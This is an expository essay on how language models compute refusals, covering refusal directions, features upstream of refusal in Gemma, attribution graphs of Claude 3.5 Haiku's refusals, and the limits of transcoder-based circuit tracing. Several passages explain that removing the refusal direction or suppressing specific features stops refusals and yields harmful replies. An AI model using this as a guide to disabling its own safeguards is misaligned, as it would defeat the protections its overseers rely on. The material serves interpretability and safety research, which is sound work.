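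The feature's label came from ordinary conversations, where it is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Here the same feature led to a wrong letter, with no "I cannot" in the reply. Its effect depends on which later parts of the model use it and what they are doing. Someone who knew only that the feature controls refusals would not have predicted the wrong letter, and counting refusals in the model's output would not have revealed it.

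### Control and explanation

It is surprisingly easy to find a direction that can make a model refuse. Liu and colleagues' measure gives one immediately. Let $d$ be the average of the output vectors for words like "I" and "Sorry", minus the average for words like "Sure" and "Here". Leaving aside the rescaling step before the output, the gap between their scores is $d \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final residual stream. If someone adds $\alpha d$ to the stream, the gap becomes

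$$d \cdot (h + \alpha d) = d \cdot h + \alpha\,(d \cdot d).$$

Since $d \cdot d$ is positive, a large enough $\alpha$ always gives the refusal words the highest scores. This works in any language model, even one that has never learned to refuse, so it only confirms that words with higher scores are more likely to appear.

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is much more informative than this. Harmful requests move the activations along it without any intervention, and removing it stops refusals that would otherwise occur. It also works on requests quite unlike the ones the researchers used to find it, such as disclosures of suicidal thoughts. The request for the heroin article moved Llama's activations further along $r$ than a request for a factual one would. On Woodward's account, which ties explanation to what would happen under interventions, this difference partly explains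 why Llama refused the first request and would accept the second, whatever the direction is called.

But knowing that a variable controls a behavior doesn't explain how the model computes that behavior. An account of refusal would also have to cover what happens after the activations move along $r$. Later layers turn the same harm score into a refusal in conversation and a tool call elsewhere, and nobody has worked out how. In a mechanism sketch such as $A \to r \to B$, the experiments show that $r$ belongs in the middle, at least for many harmful requests, but researchers can still mostly only name the steps that the two arrows represent.

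The arrow into $r$ is probably the harder of the two to explain. Many parts of the model can add to the activation along $r$, and the difference of means combines their contributions into one number per request. For the heroin article, defamation, hard drugs or more general harm could each produce the same number, and removing $r$ would stop the refusal in each case. Researchers have to look at the features that come before $r$ to tell these cases apart.

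## Tracing a single refusal through a model's features

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives a rough three-stage sketch of how refusal happens, based on the refusal direction. In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the request whether to refuse. In the middle layers, it writes the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads that signal across token positions. In the later layers, a strong enough signal leads to words such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Arditi and colleagues' experiments concern the second stage.

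### Features upstream of the refusal direction

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* is about the first stage. The researchers measured how far the activation of Gemma 2 2B extends along the refusal direction at layer 15, just before the reply. They then calculated how this number would respond to small changes in the activations at layer 5. A feature with direction $d$ gets the score

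$$\sum_i \frac{\partial\,(\hat{r} \cdot x^{(15)})}{\partial x_i^{(5)}} \cdot d,$$

where $x_i^{(5)}$ is the activation at token position $i$ in layer 5 and $x^{(15)}$ is the one at the last position in layer 15. A high score means that adding a little of the feature early on moves the later activation a long way toward refusal.

They tried this on three requests that Gemma answers but that they thought were close to being refused: a strategy for hugging a person, a lab experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The highest-scoring features for the hugging request were about sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Those for the lab experiment included death and infectious disease, and those for the payment request included scams. When the researchers added one of these features to the activations on the request, Gemma refused, usually for a reason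 that matched the feature. For example, it declined to explain how to scam people when they added the scam feature.

These features can make Gemma refuse, but they don't explain an actual refusal, because Gemma answered all three requests. A feature can also have a high score without being active. The researchers suspect that the method would find less on requests that Gemma already refuses, because the refusal signal may be so strong that small changes barely affect it. The matching grounds are also weak evidence, as a commenter pointed out, because models seem to settle on refusing before they produce a justification. Better evidence is that the top features moved the activation along the refusal direction much more than random features did. Still, the researchers wrote the three requests themselves and picked layer 5 arbitrarily.

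Explaining a particular refusal requires working backward from the reply through the features that were active. Anthropic's interpretability team did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025.

### A replacement model with 30 million features

Lindsey and colleagues report what the team found in Haiku, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method.

A sparse autoencoder can list the features in an activation, but it doesn't show how features in one layer produce features in the next. The MLP's neurons lie in between, and they are nonlinear and mostly polysemantic. A *transcoder* gets around them by imitating the MLP itself. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features at a time. Anthropic used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs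 at that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature is, $\sigma$ sets weak activity to zero, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. Training reduces the prediction error and penalizes having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

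Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. The normalized error in Haiku's reconstructed MLP outputs was 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the rate on ordinary text might be higher.

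For a single prompt, the researchers can correct the copy so that its output exactly matches Haiku's. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at the values Haiku computed. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the features are good. A transcoder with useless features would also match, with nearly all of the computation in the corrections.

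### Building and pruning the graph

An attribution graph of the corrected copy has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the corrections (which the researchers call *error nodes*), and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

which is the activity of the source times the strength of its connection to the target. Because the attention patterns are fixed and the transcoder has taken the place of the neurons, the total input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "harmful request" feature receives 3 from a feature for dangerous chemicals, 1 from a feature for requests in general, −0.5 from a feature for housework and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is 4, and anyone can see that most of this came from the chemicals.

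Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers therefore estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths, and keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of that influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. They then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and draw a simplified diagram of how the groups affect one another, which can take more than an hour for one prompt.

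Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph covers. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt. One example graph, from a transcoder with 10 million features, scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If 20% of the input at each of two steps comes from error nodes, only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the influence leads back to the prompt. Pruning lowers coverage further. Cutting a graph of how a model completes an acronym from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

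Both scores measure how much of the computation runs through features, whether or not anyone knows what those features represent, so a graph of unlabeled features could score 1.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They raise or lower a group of features in Haiku and check whether later features and the reply change as predicted. They fixed their labels and groups before looking at the results, so the results could not bias those choices.

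Part of the agreement is automatic. The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effect on features before that layer has to match the graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the reply as the most important evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the method more broadly and found that the influence the graphs predicted between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. When they disturbed the corrected copy and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged increasingly over further layers. Short links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains. This is a problem for tracing refusal, because the path from the request to "I" runs through most of the model.

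### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with both, but it will write one for either product alone. Neither word explains the refusal by itself, so the model must combine them.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I". Their simplified graph runs as follows:

1. Features for the individual words, such as "bleach" and "ammonia", become active.
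2. They activate features related to the danger of mixing these chemicals, which the request doesn't mention.
3. Those features activate a group for harmful requests, with help from features that are active whenever a person is talking to an assistant.
4. The harmful-request group activates features for an assistant refusing, which activate features that make "I" likely as the opening of a refusal.

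The graph also includes features for warning the user, which the conversation and refusal features suppress. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training favored the standard apology so strongly that it displaces a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

They tested this account by suppressing three groups of features, one at a time:

| Features suppressed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
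| Harmful requests | writes something more like a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a person and an assistant | warns at once against mixing the two |

The late warning in the first row appeared because the advertisement itself contains the words "bleach" and "ammonia", and the researchers had not suppressed anything at those positions. A simple account of refusal wouldn't predict the other two rows. Turning off "harmful request" left the information about the danger in place, and that information affected the reply in another way. If "harmful request" were just a switch between refusing and complying, turning it off should have produced an ordinary advertisement.

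This fills in part of the first stage of the sketch, which the refusal direction does not explain. The features for the danger of mixing are the obvious candidate for what separates this request from one about bleach alone. The graph shows less about how the model recognizes the danger. It has an edge from the words to the danger features, but the chemistry, or whatever Haiku has learned in its place, is somewhere in the weights behind that edge.

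Lindsey and colleagues call the interventions ablations, but they set the features to minus two or minus three times their original values, which removes the features' contribution and adds an opposite one. The experiments therefore show more clearly that these features can control the refusal than that they were necessary for it.

### A question about an unknown person

Haiku also refuses when it lacks information. Lindsey and colleagues chose a name they expected it not to know, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Haiku apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they removed the chat format and had it continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, it answered "Pickleball".

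In the graph for the chat version, features related to sports push toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active in any conversation with an assistant, so declining seems to be Haiku's default. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthens this default and also appears to become active by default whenever a name comes up.

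The researchers then asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Features related to Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". On this account, Haiku refused the Batkin question partly because nothing about the name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal.

Most of the interventions supported this. On the Batkin question, Haiku's reply originally had a 99.7% probability of opening with "I". Turning up the "known answer" features by a factor of five reduced that to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely answer, at 51%. On the Jordan question, turning up the "can't answer" features by a factor of 20 made a refusal more likely than "Basketball". But turning up the "unfamiliar name" features by the same factor left "Basketball" at 99%, although the graph implied that this should cause a refusal. At higher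 factors, the model stopped working properly before it refused.

The mechanism seems to depend on whether a name is familiar rather than on whether Haiku knows the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active on his name, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, Haiku declined to answer. Haiku initially declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but when the researchers turned those features up, it credited him with an invented work called "The Batson Principle". A model with this mechanism would refuse too rarely when it has heard of someone but knows little about them.

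Haiku's refusals about bleach and about Batkin can both begin with "I apologize", and both depend on features for conversations with an assistant. But something in the bleach request switches a refusal on, whereas the Batkin refusal is the default and happens because nothing in the request switches it off. Someone who learned how one of these refusals works could therefore be quite wrong about the other. This difference fits the separation that Joad and colleagues found in open models between directions for safety and directions for inability.

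### Two hundred harmful requests

A graph for one prompt might reflect something peculiar to that prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for features that many refusals share. They built graphs for 200 varied harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test collection, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to one another. The directions they write to fell loosely into several groups. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal in Haiku is more complicated than a single linear yes-or-no classifier, which is consistent with the work on refusal cones.

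Some of this could come from the method, because ranking by *average* influence favors features that recur. If a thousand other features each mattered a great deal on one or two requests, they would still rank low. The several dozen features may be a common core, but the ranking doesn't show how much of any one refusal they account for.

The strong connections are also less informative than they sound. For connections that hold across prompts, Lindsey and colleagues used the measure

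$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij},$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and the fraction is the average activity of $i$, counting the texts on which $j$ is more active more heavily. The fraction is meant to filter out strong weights between features that are never active together. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the correction can give a high value to a pair whose actual weight is tiny. Features that are all active on harmful requests will therefore tend to look connected, even if they barely influence one another. The same measure underlies the team's hypothesis, discussed earlier, that fine-tuning links kinds of harm learned in pretraining.

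Conversely, comparing features may understate how much refusals share, because transcoders often split one concept into several narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If "harmful request" splits in the same way, different refusals could use the same mechanism and still have few features in common.

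### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from this group. They write that even in these cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they caution against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. The method handles one output token at a time and prompts of up to about a hundred tokens. Some of its other limitations particularly affect its ability to explain refusal.

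#### Error nodes

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches it has to stop. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Haiku refused a request, written in garbled spelling, for malicious code. Refusal features were active just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders learn features from their training text and do worse on text unlike it. The graphs are therefore likely to be least informative on strange requests, where people might most want to know why a model refused or didn't. The clearer graphs, including those Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish, also contain significant contributions from error nodes.

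#### Attention patterns

The graphs show the information that attention moved from one position to another, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph connected the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but it left out the step that needed explaining, which was how the model picked B over the other options.

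A graph of a refusal can have the same gap. In the bleach case, information about the two chemicals had to come together at some position, but the graph doesn't show why it did. If a model failed to refuse because it didn't connect two parts of a request, the failure would be in the attention patterns, which the graph leaves unexplained.

#### Inactive features

On any prompt, nearly all of the 30 million features are inactive, and the graphs omit them. This keeps the graphs small enough to read, but an inactive feature can matter if something suppressed it. The researchers found that familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features only because they compared two questions that differed in the name. Without such a pair, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features for one that might have been active.

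The method is therefore better at explaining why a model refused than why it didn't. In one case where Haiku refused late, the graphs could not show why its refusal features had stayed inactive until then.

#### Unusually strong interventions

In the experiments on names, Lindsey and colleagues had to set features to between 5 and 20 times a reference value to get interesting effects. They take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

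For example, suppose ten features each add 1 to a refusal score, the model refuses when the score is above 5, and researchers have found two of the ten. Setting those two contributions to zero lowers the score from 10 to 8, and the model still refuses. Setting them to −4 each gives $8 - 8 = 0$, and the model complies. The second experiment shows that the two features push toward refusal, but the eight undiscovered features would have been enough to cause the refusal by themselves.

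Very strong interventions may also push activations to values that ordinary text never produces, where the model's behavior could have little to do with how it normally refuses. So the failed experiment with unfamiliar names may be more informative than some of the successful ones. Even a factor of 20 didn't produce the predicted refusal, so that part of the graph is probably wrong or seriously incomplete.

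#### Shortcuts in the replacement

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly by a different route from the one the model takes. The cross-layer design makes this more likely because a feature in the first layer can write directly to the last. Ameisen and colleagues compared this design with a separate transcoder for each layer, on an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark. The separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The collapsed path is much easier to read, but it could hide real steps. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features also appeared to activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction.

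*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports a cleaner test on a toy model whose true mechanism the researchers knew. The transcoder matched the model's behavior but got the pathway wrong, representing a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. Training commonly penalizes transcoders for having many active features, which can encourage this error because a shortcut needs fewer of them. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but it is a reason to doubt the exact number of steps the bleach graph shows between "harmful request" and "I".

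### Tracing since March 2025

Researchers have made the most direct progress on attention. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, an attention head computes a score of the form

$$x_i^{\top} M\, x_j,$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix for that head. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over *pairs* of features, one at each position. A pair such as "asks for instructions" and "explosives" might have a large positive term, which would help explain why the head connects those two parts of a request. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 235 active features at each position, one head has about 55,000 of them to consider for each pair of positions.

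*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to include those interactions in attribution graphs. The original graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so they would not have shown, for example, how a refusal feature led Haiku to wrong multiple-choice answers by lowering attention to the correct option.

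The general problem is still open. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the premise that researchers lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. It splits the space in which attention heads compare positions into a few parts that people can interpret. Some represent categories of meaning, and others track which items belong together. The second kind would be useful for requests like the one about bleach and ammonia, where the danger depends on the combination.

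Other researchers do without the graph and study only what a model represents partway through its computation. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* translates activations in the middle layers into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number in a computation changes when each earlier number changes slightly. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to read concepts from an activation. Some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was more reliable at finding the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

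The update doesn't cover refusal, but the lens could provide a separate check on the bleach graph. If it returned "toxic" from the middle layers on the request for both chemicals but not on the request for bleach alone, that would support the step about the danger of mixing without relying on a transcoder. Researchers would still need an intervention, or a graph they had good reason to trust, to show that the refusal depended on that step.

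People outside Anthropic can now draw such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for popular models with public weights, and Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations. These tools let researchers combine the two main lines of evidence about refusal, which have been hard to compare because the refusal direction comes mostly from open models and the bleach graph comes from Claude. With a graph of a refusal in Gemma, a researcher could measure how much each feature adds along Gemma's refusal direction, then check whether removing that direction cuts the path from the harmful-request features to the word "I".

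## The argument from innumerable unobserved contributors

Even a good attribution graph of a refusal leaves out most of what happens inside the model during that refusal. One could conclude that nobody will ever fully explain why a model refuses:

1. Each refusal depends on a vast number of contributors.
2. Most of these contributors are uninterpreted.
3. A full explanation has to include them all.
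4. So nobody can fully explain a refusal.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all three premises are true. Most contributors have not been interpreted so far, but the conclusion is about what anyone could ever do. Accepting the argument also requires believing that most contributors will stay uninterpreted. Calling them "unobserved" makes that sound more likely than it is, because anyone with the weights can record all of them. The premises also have problems.

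### How many contributors are there?

It is easy to arrive at enormous numbers. A 32-layer model such as Llama-3 8B has 64 sublayers, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer. Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the earlier contents in place, so information can either go through a sublayer or skip it. With one layer there are four routes: skip both parts, go through attention only, go through the MLP only, or go through attention and then the MLP. Each further sublayer doubles the number, which gives

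$$2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$$

paths at a single token position. Attention also moves information between positions, which adds many more.

But these 18 quintillion paths overlap, so they are not separate contributors. A city grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, but only 22 streets, and a person who knows the streets knows all the routes. The effects of different paths also can't always be separated. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount, if any, by which its input exceeds 1, and one path brings it 0.9 while another brings 0.3. Either path alone produces no output, but together they produce 0.2, and there is no obviously correct way to divide that between them.

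The number of parts is large but finite. Llama has 8 billion weights and produces roughly 590,000 activations per token, not counting attention, so a request of a hundred tokens produces about 59 million activations.

Only the possible descriptions of these parts are uncountable, because the directions in a space form a continuum. In two dimensions, the activation $(6, 4)$ extends 7.2 along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, 6.8 along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and some other amount along each of the infinitely many directions between them. The numbers 6 and 4 determine all these amounts, so listing more directions adds descriptions of the same activation rather than more contributors. For the same reason, a refusal does not have uncountably many causes just because every direction in a refusal cone can affect it.

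So the first premise is true if "vast" means millions or billions. The premise doesn't imply that the contributors matter equally.

### Thirteen components out of 27

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured how unequal the contributions are. In each of four open models, they found the layer at which removing the refusal direction led to the most harmful replies. They then asked which earlier components (whole attention or MLP sublayers) had put the direction there.

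To find out, they removed the direction from the outputs of individual components before those outputs reached the residual stream. They began by intervening on every earlier component, then dropped the least important ones from the intervention one at a time until dropping another would have clearly weakened the effect. The table shows which components remained. The third column compares the effect of intervening on them with that of removing the direction from the residual stream itself, and the last column gives the success rate when they intervened only on the dropped components.

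| Model | Components needed | Share of the full effect | Success rate for the spared components alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 91% | 34.6% |

Across the models, 28% to 48% of the components were enough to produce 88% to 101% of the effect. Smaller sets may exist, because the researchers couldn't test all of the roughly 550 billion subsets of 39 components. But when they broke ties at random and repeated the search, a core of 8 to 12 components stayed the same. This core was much more stable than the refusal circuits Yu and colleagues found in repeated searches.

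This is good evidence that some components contribute more to the refusal direction than others. It is weaker evidence that refusal is simple, because each of these components is large. The eight MLPs in Gemma's set contain more than 70,000 neurons.

The components in these sets also produce only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest comes from spared components whose individual contributions were small. In Gemma and Phi, a good part of the average difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore comes from components that hardly affected the outcome when the researchers intervened on them alone. Hempel's distinction between a change and its amount applies here. The small contributions are needed to explain exactly how far a request moves the activations along the direction, but they may not be needed to explain why the model refused. In Qwen, they seem to matter for some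 refusals too.

A component's average contribution to the refusal direction can also be a poor guide to its importance. Two of the MLPs in Qwen's set push against the direction on average, yet sparing one of them would have lowered the success rate by around 10 percentage points. A researcher who ranked components only by how much they add to the direction would have discarded both.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

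The premise that most contributors are uninterpreted gets much of its support from sparse autoencoders. Besides features that nobody can label, an autoencoder leaves an error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides this error into three parts. For an activation $x$, one can write them as

$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} w_i y_i + \text{Dense}(x) - \text{Introduced}(x).$$

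The sum covers features $y_i$, with strengths $w_i$, that the model uses but the autoencoder hasn't learned. $\text{Dense}(x)$ is the part of the activation that isn't a sum of a few features. $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is what the autoencoder adds by mistake.

A bigger autoencoder might learn the missing features, but it would still have trouble with the dense part, which is not made of such features. The introduced part isn't in the model, so counting it makes the model look harder to interpret than it is. To estimate the sizes of these parts, the researchers measured how much of the error a linear formula could predict from the activation. They hypothesize that the predictable portion is mostly missing features and dense material, and that the rest is mostly introduced.

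The error can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a comment that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The interpretability researcher Leo Gao and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind largely agreed, though Nanda added that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well.

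In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an autoencoder that used 50 of its 32,768 features explained only half the variance in a model's refusal-related activations. Some of the unexplained variance could be due to the researchers having trained the autoencoder on the model's base version and applied it to the chat version.

The features the autoencoder did find were also hard to interpret correctly. One that seemed to represent words like "Sorry" and "Oops" was active on 97% of refusals, but the model's replies never used those words, and strengthening the feature didn't produce them. A different feature produced the word that opened the refusals. Counting the "Sorry" feature as interpreted because of its label would have been a mistake about what it does.

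Researchers also cannot count the uninterpreted contributors by counting unlabeled features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) mention in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The number of unlabeled features therefore depends partly on which autoencoder a researcher trained.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

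Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable, but several now think this was too pessimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models make sense without an autoencoder. He had earlier helped establish the view that neurons were unreadable.

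A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures use different models and measures, so they don't give a rate of progress, but they show that it is risky to assume a neuron not yet interpreted never will be.

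His explanation is that neurons often branch out from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of texts could easily think the neuron detected unrelated things.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the 90% as precise. The number depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. Even if the 90% is accurate, it leaves much unexplained. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% is between 65,000 and 131,000 poles.

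Other work supports parts of his case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model uses only some groups of its neurons, called experts, on each token. When the researchers switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons that were least active on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

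They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons and tested them. A model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed a neuron and replaced its activity with what a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The second test is much harder, because random text is usually easy to rule out.

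*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about password-cracking software and to an unrelated one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

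#### Objections

The essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes several skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

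The 90% and 0.01% figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first is the share of neuron poles that a person can describe, and the second is a rough judgment of how much of the model's working anyone understands. A person could describe most of the poles and still understand very little of how the model works, just as someone could describe 90% of the words in a legal code and understand very little of the law.

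Another objection concerns the text that researchers use. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a theory should be judged on unfamiliar cases, and wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, malicious requests and attempts to get around safeguards. Such tests matter a great deal for refusal, because ordinary text contains few harmful requests to a chatbot.

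An average over ordinary text can hide a complete failure on refusals. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2 and one token in 10,000 is the opening word of a refusal. If switching off weak neurons raised the error on that token by 10, the model might stop refusing. The average would rise by $10/10{,}000 = 0.001$, which is 0.05%. So when the average rises by 2.9%, refusals may have disappeared or hardly changed.

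### Readable parts and a readable whole

Even if nearly every neuron has a short, accurate description, a refusal could still be hard to understand because so many neurons take part in it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%.

Bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

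At ten seconds per description, reading the descriptions of roughly 286,000 neurons for one token would take 33 days without a break. The reader would then know what each neuron does but not how the neurons affect one another, and they form about 41 billion pairs. *Media Monitor* notes that Cammarata himself accepts that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

This number probably overstates the difficulty for refusal. It includes the neurons needed for grammar, spelling and everything else involved in predicting the next word almost as well as before. Most of those neurons would do the same thing whether Llama refused the heroin article or wrote a factual one, so an explanation of that contrast could leave them out.

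People also rarely understand large things one part at a time. Nobody would learn how a company makes money by reading 286,000 receipts, however clear each one is. They would read the accounts, which group the receipts into a few dozen totals. Shone and Dunlap offer some hope that neurons can be grouped like this. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If refusals work the same way, a researcher might replace 4,000 descriptions with "neurons about poisons" and lose little. Neuron-by-neuron scores can't establish whether such groups exist for refusal, or whether their totals predict it.

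### When small contributors add up

The premise that a full explanation must include every contributor depends partly on whether small contributors can change the outcome. An invented example shows when they can.

Suppose a model refuses when a margin is above zero. On a certain kind of request, the parts that researchers have interpreted add up to $+6$. Another 10,000 parts, which nobody has interpreted, each contribute either $+0.02$ or $-0.02$. If their signs are random and independent, the sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

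$$0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2.$$

The uninterpreted parts would have to add up to $-6$ or lower to prevent the refusal. A sum that low is three standard deviations below the average and occurs on about one request in 740. Changing the sign of any one part would change the outcome even less often, on about one request in 11,000.

In this case, someone who knew nothing about the 10,000 uninterpreted parts could say that the model refuses because of the interpreted ones, and would nearly always be right. Adding the uninterpreted parts would explain why the margin was 5.3 rather than 6.4, which few people want to know.

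Now suppose that something about the request lowers each of the 10,000 contributions by 0.001. This is a twentieth of a contribution's size, and a researcher who examined any one part would probably dismiss it. But together the shifts add

$$10{,}000 \times (-0.001) = -10,$$

which brings the average margin down to $-4$. The model now complies about 98% of the time, although every interpreted part still favors refusing as strongly as before.

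So the number of small contributors matters less than whether they push in the same direction. In real models, they sometimes do. Together, the small components that Siu and colleagues spared supply 37% to 50% of the refusal direction. If they had pushed in random directions, their contributions would have largely canceled out. Each model has only 14 to 28 such components, but there is reason to expect something similar on a smaller scale. Training adjusts billions of weights slightly in whatever direction improves the score, so fine-tuning on refusals should leave many tiny changes that push the same way.

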